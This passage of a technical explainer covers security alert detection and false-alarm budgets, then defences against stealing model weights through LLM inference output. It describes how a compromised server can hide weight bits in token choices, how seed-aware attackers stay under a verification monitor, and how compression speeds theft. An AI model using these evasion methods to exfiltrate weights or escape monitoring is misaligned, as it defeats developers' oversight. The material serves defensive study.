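In the organisation of 2,000 people, 20 of the 1,000,000 events on a bad day are hostile, so p is 0.00002. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Then

precision = (0.00002 × 0.9) / (0.00002 × 0.9 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.018

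The detector flags 18 of the 20 hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its alerts are real. A team that read 50 of these alerts at random would probably find one real alert or none.

Changing the two rates has very different effects:

| Recall | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
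| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| 45% | 0.003% | 9 | 30 | 23% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision. A detector that rarely flags harmless events has far better precision than the first one, even if it misses more than half of the hostile events.

The team can read every alert on the bad day only if there are no more than 50. Since 18 are real, at most 32 can be false, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.003%, or one harmless event in 31,000. On a day without an attack, the team could tolerate 0.005%.

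Even 38% precision applies only to the bad day. If such a day comes once a month, the detector raises about 900 false alarms that month for the same 18 real alerts, and precision falls back to 2%. A team that doesn't know how often it is attacked can still calculate the number of false alarms, because that number hardly depends on p.

Axelsson used the same base rate and found that a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson concluded from the few published tests available in 2000 that anomaly detectors missed this target by several orders of magnitude, while some signature detectors came close. Axelsson conceded that the scenario might be too harsh on anomaly detectors, because someone using a stolen account may leave many more than ten records, giving the detector more chances to notice.

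### Counting the decisions

The number of false alarms is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless cases the detector judges. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors for industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds. That is 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day. In the organisation of 2,000, where the detector judges every event, the same rate produces 1,000.

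A detector with a low false positive rate can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) describes a neural network with a false positive rate of 2%, down from about 5.5% with an older method. By the paper's estimate, a company network handles at least 50,000 connections an hour, so the neural network would raise about 1,000 false alerts an hour, or 24,000 a day.

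An organisation can reduce the number of decisions by grouping events. If the detector gives each of the 2,000 people one score a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces two false alarms a day. But an alert may then arrive hours after the theft, and a single hostile event may be hard to notice among a person's 500 ordinary ones.

Running several tests at once increases the number again. One way to set a threshold is to calculate how likely a harmless event is to look at least this unusual, and to raise an alert when that probability, the p-value, is below a chosen limit. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019), in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, note that this puts a firm bound on the alert rate. But the bound applies to each test separately. If a detector runs k independent tests, each with a false positive rate of α, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless case is

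1 − (1 − α)^k

Suppose the detector checks 16 aspects of each person's day, such as new devices, unusual hours and the amount of data read, and each check has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The combined rate is about 1.6%, so the detector flags 32 harmless people a day instead of two. To get back to two, each check would need a rate of about 0.006%.

### Where false alarms come from

These calculations treat false alarms as random errors, but many have an ordinary explanation, such as an engineer opening 400 files to move a project.

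Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured this at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitoring tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day, 14.4 million in all. The researchers sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---:|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
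| Correct matches with a harmless explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Among the harmless alerts, 2.7 million came from outside companies the centre had asked to test its security, and 2.6 million only reported events such as logging failures. Another 1.4 million mostly concerned websites the centre hosted for other organisations. More accurate rules would not have prevented most of these alerts, because the rules had detected what they were written to detect. To dismiss them, the team needed to know which tests it had commissioned and which websites it hosted.

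The 0.01% is a share of alerts, so it measures precision rather than the base rate of attacks. It comes from only three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organisations may see different proportions. Despite the large number of alerts, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

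*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules caused significantly more work if they matched a general characteristic of attacks, repeated an alert without limit, or did not distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. But general rules are supposed to catch more variants of an attack, so narrowing them may reduce recall.

A simulation can show the causes more clearly, because its designer knows which events are hostile. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems, with 200 employees, 35 types of log and about 415,000 events a day. The simulation also included harmless activity that resembled attacks. Several causes of false alarms stand out:

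- Rare but legitimate work: An engineer dealing with an outage may take emergency access, log in to production servers and run unusual commands. Product launches create new programs that read data for the first time, and nightly backups raise one type of traffic to about 30 times its daytime level.
- First-time pairings: Someone who gets a new laptop or helps another team creates combinations of person and machine that the detector has never seen.
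- Changing habits: A launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised the false alarms from individual baselines from 317 to 393 a day. Zohrevand and Glässer add that a model may miss patterns that recur only rarely, as the closing of a company's annual accounts does.
- Missing identity records: Without a list of who owned which device, the system treated an employee's account and laptop as unrelated, and both could raise an alert about the same activity. False alarms from one method rose from 31 to 51 a day.

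### Recall within an alert budget

Canale compared detectors by their *recall within an alert budget*. This is the share of attacks found by going through the alerts from the highest score to the lowest and stopping before the number of false alarms exceeds the budget.

Suppose there are four attacks and the budget is two false alarms. One detector ranks three attacks and two false alarms at the top and misses the fourth attack, so its recall within the budget is 75%. Another detector finds all four attacks but scores three false alarms above all of them, so its recall within the budget is zero even though its overall recall is 100%.

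A detector can therefore improve on this measure by ranking its true detections above its false alarms, even if it finds no more attacks. Canale tested two ways of doing this.

### Discounting common signals and linking accounts

The first method adds up evidence about each account, device or program, and gives less weight to signals that occur often. Each signal has a score s between 0 and 1, and its rule fires f times a day across the company. The signal's weight is

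w = s / (1 + f/10)

When a new signal arrives, the system updates the risk r of the account it concerns:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals contributed or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5. The risk halves every six hours, so older evidence counts for less.

For example, suppose four signals all have a score of 0.8:

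| Signal | Times a day | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| First login to a machine | 390 | 0.02 |
| Production tool used at night | 6 | 0.50 |
| Emergency access with no recorded outage | 2 | 0.67 |
| Unusual command in a server program | 2 | 0.67 |

An honest engineer who logs in to three new machines in quick succession has a risk of 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06. Without the discount, the risk would be 1 − 0.2³, or 0.99, and the system would raise an alert. An account that takes emergency access and then uses a production tool at night has a risk of 1 − 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.83, which is high enough to raise an alert even with the discount.

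The second method also links accounts, devices, programs and data that appear in the same events. When a signal concerns one of them, each of its neighbours receives 40% of the signal's weight. Suppose an account takes emergency access and connects to a server program, which then runs an unusual command. The account and the program each have a risk of 0.67 from their own signals, just below the threshold. The link passes 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27, to each. If the system combines this with the existing risk in the same way, both reach 1 − 0.33 × 0.73, or about 0.76, and each raises an alert.

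Anything with more than 150 neighbours does not pass risk on, because otherwise one suspicious login to a shared service could raise the risk of everyone who uses it. Only accounts, devices and programs directly involved in a signal can trigger an alert.

### What the simulation found

Canale ran the simulation ten times, with about 52 attacks of 26 types in each run. Each run covered 36 hours, and the detectors spent the first 12 learning what was normal. The budget was ten false alarms a day:

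| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found, all alerts | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Individual baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Combined signals, weak discount | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Combined signals, strong discount | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules alone | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, strong discount | 11 | 63% | 63% |
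| The same, with links | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures found more attacks than any other method in the table, but none within the budget. The strong discount (the formula above) found no more attacks than a weaker one that grew with the logarithm of f, but it cut false alarms by about 90%, which raised recall within the budget from 10% to 49%.

Part of the increase from 49% to 71% came from tuning the rules. Canale recorded which rules fired during harmless activity, and on which accounts and machines, and then ignored those combinations. This raised the figure to 63%, and the links added the remaining eight percentage points. Tuned rules reached 52% without combining signals, so an organisation that already maintains its rules well should expect a smaller benefit than the comparison with signatures suggests.

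The links helped mainly with attacks that left traces in several parts of the company's systems, such as staff access records and production servers. With the same signals and budget, they raised recall on these attacks from 62% to 81%. For attacks visible in only one part, recall rose from 63% to 66%.

Each exception added during tuning stops the system from reporting one rule's alerts for one account, even if an attacker later takes over that account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay there.

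### How far the results apply elsewhere

Canale, who worked alone, describes the simulation's positive results as best cases, because every system kept logs and the identity records were complete. Even under those conditions, recall fell sharply on attack types written after the tuning, and some thefts visible in only one log were missed by every method that stayed within the budget.

The simulation also contained about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would see. At 71% recall, the best method finds about 25 of them a day and raises about ten false alarms. If a real company had one attack a month and everything else stayed the same, its analysts would read about 420 false alarms for each attack the system found.

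Recall within a budget is also somewhat optimistic because the calculation uses the correct answers to find the best threshold, whereas a working team has to set the threshold beforehand. Canale tested this by choosing thresholds on three runs and applying them unchanged to the other seven. The method with links still found 71% of attacks, but it averaged 10.9 false alarms a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven runs. Recall for tuned rules alone fell from 51% to 43%, partly because many of their alerts had the same score, so a threshold had to keep or drop them together.

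*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) reports a related problem with a different type of detector. A threshold chosen on harmless data did not necessarily produce a stable number of false alarms. Before relying on a detector, a team should run it on several weeks of its own logs, including busy periods such as a product launch, and count the alerts for each day. An average alone would hide the days when the team could not keep up with the alerts.

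Detection gets harder as an organisation grows if its limit on false alarms stays the same. Canale increased the traffic and the number of people tenfold, to the 2,000 people of the running example, but kept the limit of ten false alarms a day. The recall of one method, which sent severe rule matches straight to analysts and combined the other signals, fell from 62% to 32%. A company ten times as large might also employ more analysts, which would offset some of the loss. The false alarms from signatures would still overwhelm them, because these rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day.

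The results were much worse on real data. Canale applied the methods to 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The records included logins by a red team, people employed to imitate attackers. The individual baselines treated a user's first login to any machine as a warning sign. They found 37% of the 169 red-team cases but raised about 32,000 false alarms a day, because honest users constantly logged in to machines that were new to them.

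The discount removed nearly all of these alerts, including the correct ones. If a single rule fires 32,000 times a day, a signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.00025. Even 1,000 such signals in quick succession would raise an account's risk to only 0.22. In the simulation, other logs could supply the missing evidence, but the Los Alamos data contained only logins and had no records linking people to devices. The method raised about three alerts a day, and none concerned the red team. With an added neural network that estimated how likely each connection was, the method raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 cases, and 7.5 false alarms a day.

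## Detecting data that leaves slowly or in disguise

Exfiltration detectors measure how much data leaves, where it goes, when it goes and what it looks like. A thief can make each of these look more normal, but at some cost:

| Measurement | Possible sign of theft | Harmless cause | What hiding it costs the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more data than usual | Somebody is moving a project | Sending less each day takes longer |
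| Destination | An address the account has never used | A new supplier | The thief needs access to a familiar destination |
| Timing | Transfers at odd hours or regular intervals | A scheduled backup | Waiting for busy hours slows the theft |
| Content | Encrypted or strange-looking data | A confidential file for a client | Disguised data takes up more space |

A crude disguise can create its own pattern. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) notes that a thief who cuts a file into equal pieces to stay under a size limit produces transfers of unusually consistent size. Malware that contacts its operator at intervals often randomizes their length, so *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) recommends studying the distribution of the intervals instead of looking for a fixed period.

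### The choice between speed and concealment

A thief who sends data quickly is easier to notice, while one who sends it slowly gives the security team more time. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, treat this as a game in which the thief knows the detector and chooses how much to send:

expected gain = (1 − chance of detection) × amount sent

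Suppose a thief can send 10, 50 or 100 MB an hour, and the detector catches these amounts 5%, 40% and 90% of the time. If the thief gets nothing when caught, the expected gains are 9.5, 30 and 10 MB, so the thief sends 50. To limit the expected gain to 20 MB at any rate, the detector has to flag R MB an hour with a probability of at least 1 − 20/R, which is 60% for 50 MB and 80% for 100 MB. It can ignore anything up to 20 MB. A lower target would mean flagging more honest transfers, so how low it can go depends on how many false alarms the team can tolerate.

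In practice, a detector often can't separate the thief's traffic from the victim's. If the thief uploads files through the victim's own Dropbox folder, the network may record only their combined hourly total. Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network to detect theft in such combined traffic. Thieves can also smuggle data out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, by hiding it in the names they look up. The network was tested on 20,000 real DNS queries. An attacker who knew the detector could expect to gain 46% more against the best of four ordinary anomaly detectors than against the new one, and 123% more against the worst. All five detectors operated at a false positive rate of about 5%, which would produce more false alarms than most teams could handle because harmless events are so common.

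*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) fixes the total amount of data and lets the attacker choose how many days to spread it over. In this model, the best alert threshold minimises the sum of inspection costs and expected losses, so it depends on what the data are worth.

### Baselines that take account of the hour

The single-log thefts that Canale's methods missed within the alert budget involved reading an entire database table, scanning a whole data store, or copying unusual amounts of data between data centres. None of the existing baselines measured the relevant volume.

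Canale added baselines for the number of rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day. For copying between data centres, the baselines covered the bytes sent in each ten-minute period for each type of traffic. The score was the number of standard deviations above the average, as in the earlier example of the engineer's files, but Canale calculated it from the logarithms of the volumes.

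A small example shows why the hour matters. Suppose a link normally carries 1 GB every ten minutes, but 30 GB during a backup from 01:00 to 04:30. The base-10 logarithms are 0 and 1.48, and at any given hour they have a standard deviation of 0.1. A thief then sends an extra 9 GB:

| Event | Score against the same hour | Score against all hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Theft at 15:00 (10 GB in total) | 10 | 1.5 |
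| Ordinary backup (30 GB) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Theft during the backup (39 GB in total) | 1.1 | 2.6 |

A baseline built from all hours makes the afternoon theft look more normal than the backup, so any threshold that catches the theft also flags the backup every night. The theft stands out clearly against a baseline for the same hour of the day. A thief who waits for the backup is still hard to detect with either baseline.

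The hourly baselines found 29 of the 39 bulk thefts in the simulation: 14 of 15 table exports, eight of ten scans and seven of 14 copying spikes. They raised no false alarms of their own and increased the whole system's recall from 71% to 80%. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24 of the thefts. They did as well on table exports and scans but caught only two copying spikes, and they raised ten false alarms, all from nightly backups.

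This result somewhat overstates how well the baselines work, because Canale wrote them after seeing which thefts the system missed. In runs with late logs and changing work habits, the baselines detected 17 of 27 thefts. A more detailed baseline also needs more history. If an account had fewer than five records for a table at a given hour, Canale's detector used the account's other hours, then its other tables, and finally other people who read the same table. New accounts therefore get a much coarser check. An attacker can also still shift a baseline that keeps updating.

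### Stolen data inside a model's answers

The volume and destination of traffic are much less useful when the stolen data travel inside messages that the organisation has to send anyway. An AI company's inference server, the computer that holds a model's weights and generates its answers, sends text to customers all day. An attacker who controls the server can hide data in that text. When two words fit equally well, for example, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can then collect and decode the answers.

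A content filter can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of digits or text to which a language model assigns very low probability, but it can catch little when every word is plausible. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the defender's knowledge of exactly how an honest server would have chosen each word.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method of sampling, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can reproduce them. The check works as follows:

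1. A gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted verification server selects some of the answers at random.
3. It runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones the customer received, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

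The verification server reads the whole answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it token by token. At each position it uses the preceding words of the actual answer, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

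The method works only if the attacker can't control the signals it relies on. The attacker must be unable to alter the logs, tamper with the verification server, predict which answers it will check or choose the seeds. If the attacker could choose the seeds, the compromised server could try many until one produced an answer that carried the right message, and that answer would pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude other routes out of the server, such as signals hidden in the timing of answers.

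### Why honest answers sometimes fail the check

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 101. Inference servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The model's scores therefore vary slightly from run to run. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

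The verification server has to tolerate some of these mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them, but Rinberg and colleagues limit how much. A choice among n acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries nothing, a position with two carries at most one bit, and a position with eight carries at most three. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, an answer can carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

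The verification server estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch. If rounding is a plausible cause, the server labels the token "safe." If not, it labels the token "suspicious" when the model ranked it highly before adding the random numbers, and "dangerous" otherwise.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers report that this leaves an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, slowing the leak by a factor of more than 200. They put the original capacity at about 16 bits per token, enough to pick any token in the vocabulary, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits. But an attacker who used all 16 bits would send gibberish, which a simple content filter could catch, and the slowdown is smaller for an attacker who already has to write natural text. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) also found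 that an attacker who chooses the prompts can double the leak, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

Two other figures in the paper are unclear. The abstract gives a false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² %, which is 0.01%. The results appear only in graphs, with no table of exact values to show which is right. The paper also says that, with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the defence extends the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. This is correct if "Gb" means gigabytes. If it means gigabits, the usual reading, the theft would take about eight days without the defence and more than 1,600 with it.

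### Repeated checks and false alarms

The false positive rate is the share of harmless tokens that the verification server labels dangerous. At a rate of 1%, about 99% of harmless 500-token answers would contain at least one mislabeled token. At 0.01%, about 5% would. Even the lower rate is too high for a system that raises an alarm at the first token labeled dangerous, because false alarms add up as it checks new answers.

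A test that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless answers has the same problem. Errors accumulate over repeated checks as they do over several tests run at once, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The team could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.004% per answer, which would cut the chance of a false alarm in 250 answers to about 1%. But that chance would keep rising with further answers, and the stricter test would miss more leaks. If monitoring never ends, any fixed rate above zero eventually produces a false alarm.

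In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Across four models, it raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of sequences of 250 harmless answers. It also missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly, which count at worst as suspicious, not dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had left each organisation to decide how to combine the evidence, and had not proposed this rule themselves.

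The test also gives some indication of the disputed false positive rate. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% of harmless sequences triggered an alarm, which corresponds to a dangerous token in about 1.6% of answers. If each of those answers contained one such token, the rate would be roughly 0.008% of tokens. This is close to the lower of the two published figures, although it comes from a different model.

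### Evidence as a running bet

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose an alarm that combines weak evidence from many answers. Counting answers with a mismatch would reveal little, because 41% to 87% of harmless answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Their monitor also uses the margin, the gap between the two highest totals when the verification server repeats the choice. Rounding easily reverses a narrow gap but rarely a wide one. Mismatches occurred in 10% to 40% of tokens at the narrowest margins and in less than 0.1% at the widest.

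The monitor records whether each answer contains a mismatch above each of seven margins. The researchers used 125 harmless answers to choose the margins and another 125 to estimate how often harmless answers exceed each one. They used a cautious upper estimate of this rate, q, to reduce the chance that an unlucky sample would make honest answers look suspicious.

For each event, the monitor then makes imaginary bets that it will happen more often than q. It starts with one unit of money and after every answer multiplies what it has by

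1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. The monitor bets more when the event has recently happened more often than expected, and nothing when it hasn't.

Suppose q is 10% and the event has occurred in half of the answers so far. The monitor's formula then sets λ to about 4.44, which multiplies the money by 5 if the event happens and by 5/9 if it doesn't. On harmless answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the monitor can't expect to gain money. If a leak makes the event happen in every other answer, each pair of answers multiplies the money by 25/9, so one unit grows to about 459 after 12 answers.

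The monitor averages the money from its seven series of bets and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, shows that somebody who starts with one unit and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated a normal rate, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

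This guarantee requires that the calibration answers come from an uncompromised server and that the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay the same. If customers start asking for much longer answers, for example, each answer has more chances to contain a mismatch, so the team needs to recalibrate the monitor.

### Leaks the monitor caught and missed

The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. A *seed-blind* attacker doesn't know which token the seed prescribes, so some of the resulting mismatches have wide margins that rounding rarely explains. A *seed-aware* attacker knows the seed and changes tokens only where the top two are nearly tied. The table shows the results for seed-blind leaks and for the fastest seed-aware leak tested on each model:

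| Model | Seed-blind leak: median answers before the alarm | Seed-aware leak: bits per token | Seed-aware leak: caught within 250 answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every seed-blind leak and raised no false alarms. Slower seed-aware leaks were harder to catch. On Llama, the share caught fell to 46% at 0.018 bits per token and to zero at 0.007. On Qwen3-32B, cutting the rate from 0.047 to 0.026 bits raised the median number of answers before an alarm from 30 to 85.

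OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced more harmless mismatches at wide margins, which gave the attacker more cover. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. A tiny rounding difference might change which part they use and so affect the scores more, but four models are too few to establish this as the cause.

For each result, the researchers drew 1,000 sequences repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent trials. They also generated answers one request at a time. A busy server handles many requests together, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as the most common source of numerical noise, so harmless mismatches may be more common in normal service.

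The results strongly support keeping the seed off the inference server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted machine could supply the random numbers one token at a time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that a seed would stay secret after an attacker takes full control of a server, so they tested attackers with and without it. Their attackers also relied on the customer's side receiving the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Withholding these probabilities, as some providers do, would defeat this decoding method but not every possible one.

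### What a slow leak can carry

How much an undetected leak matters depends on the size of the secret. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate that went completely undetected, an attacker would need about 270 trillion tokens to leak it. A service that sends 1,000 GB of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, assuming four bytes each, so the theft would take almost three years even if every answer carried stolen data. By then the model might have lost much of its value.

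Even at 0.0068 bits per token, the slowest leak tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 256-bit encryption key can leak in about 38,000 tokens. That is roughly 135 answers of the test's average length, and the monitor never caught this leak within 250 answers. A key can also be worth as much as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from another system and then needs only the key. Replaying answers therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets stored on the same server.

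### Compressing the weights first

An attacker can steal a model's weights faster by compressing them before sending them. Companies also compress models, but they need the compressed model to run efficiently. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that normally uses 16 bits for each parameter. The original model scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%. After compression to 1.15 bits, about 14 times smaller, and further training on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, about 28 times smaller, it scored 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much further training.

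To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues calculate how many days it takes:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each customer account receives a day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day, the attacker succeeds with probability

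(1 − p)^T

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of the output and faces a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. Putting their estimates into the formulas gives:

| Daily output per account | Full weights: days | Full weights: success | Compressed to 1/32: days | Compressed to 1/32: success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
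| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 0.25% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

Compression makes an almost hopeless theft likely to succeed when the output is only text, but with richer output the attacker would probably succeed without it. The assumed compression to 1/32 is somewhat more extreme than the compression tested on Qwen2-1.5B. Brown and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy in their individual weights, but they didn't test how well the largest models worked after compression.

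The daily chance of discovery is also a guess. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed about 15% of the time instead of 83%. The model keeps this daily chance fixed however fast the attacker works, and leaves out the chance that somebody notices the server compressing the weights.

Checking answers would change the result much more. If it limited hidden data to 0.03 bits per token (about a thousandth of the text instead of a tenth), the compressed text-only theft would take about 20,000 days. With p at 0.1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding would be about one in 500 million.

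### Limiting outbound traffic

An organisation can also put a fixed cap on how much data its inference servers send out. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic uses such limits. But the cap has to leave room for all legitimate answers, which may total many gigabytes a day for a large service.

The table shows how the cap combines with the other measures for a 1 TB model and a limit of 1,000 GB a day. It assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer:

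| What the attacker can hide | Full weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data in every byte | 1 day | 45 minutes |
| 0.5% of the traffic | 200 days | 6 days |
| 0.03 bits per token | 1,070 days | 33 days |

Compression undoes much of the benefit of checking answers. A 100 GB cap would make every theft in the table take ten times as long, if customers could still get the answers they need.

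Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech. The server that holds the weights then needs only enough bandwidth for text, even if customers receive video. Rinberg and colleagues recommend releasing an answer only if it matches an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data by itself.

Making the weights harder to steal helped less. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also considered regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this mathematically, although the researchers recovered a single layer much more easily than a whole model.

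They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after training the model further. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark can help investigators trace a stolen model to the server it came from, but it can't stop the theft.

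## What constant false alarms do to the people who review them

Analysts with alert fatigue may take longer to work through their alerts, dismiss them by reflex, or switch off the rules that produce them. Similarly, people who review an AI agent's commands may start to approve them without reading them.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, propose several measures. One is the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Another is the accuracy that an analyst loses during a shift:

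loss = accuracy at the start − accuracy after t hours

An analyst might judge 95% of alerts correctly in the first hour and 80% in the sixth. Each team decides how large a drop in accuracy it can tolerate.

Counting unread alerts can mislead, because alerts also go unread when a team is too small. Measuring how often analysts judge alerts correctly requires knowing the right answers, so somebody must plant test alerts or recheck old decisions. Speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since an analyst who closes an alert in five seconds may have recognised a routine backup.

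*Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a controlled experiment in which 51 participants each judged 50 simulated alerts about impossible travel. Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% (43 of 50) were false for the other 26. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that the group with more false alarms was 40% slower and had 47% lower precision, comparing medians. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

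The fall in precision may come mostly from the higher share of false alerts in the second group. Suppose every participant recognises 80% of real alerts and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. In the first group, a participant labels 20 real and 5 false alerts as attacks, so precision is 80%. In the second, a participant with the same judgement labels on average 5.6 real and 8.6 false alerts as attacks, so precision is 39%. The slower work is therefore better evidence that false alarms affect people. But the median participant finished in about 16 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over a shift or a year.

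### What security analysts report

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts, and interviews with 21 people in seven such centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them.

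The interviews showed that analysts used "false positive" for two things. In a *false alarm*, the tool is wrong. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale raised an alarm about an attack. A *benign trigger* is a correct alarm about activity that is harmless or whose risk the organisation has accepted, such as running an outdated version of Java for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, which fits the records of the supercomputing centre described earlier.

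Analysts often did not know enough about the business to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a flood of unusual network messages before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. One analyst investigated heavy traffic to an outside company, then found that the customer had just bought that company.

Analysts lost respect for tools that didn't explain their alarms. Some commercial products gave only a one-sentence description and kept the detection logic secret, so the analyst had to work out what had happened from raw network data. In centres that monitored other companies' networks, analysts passed on many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something, and the customer then had to check them.

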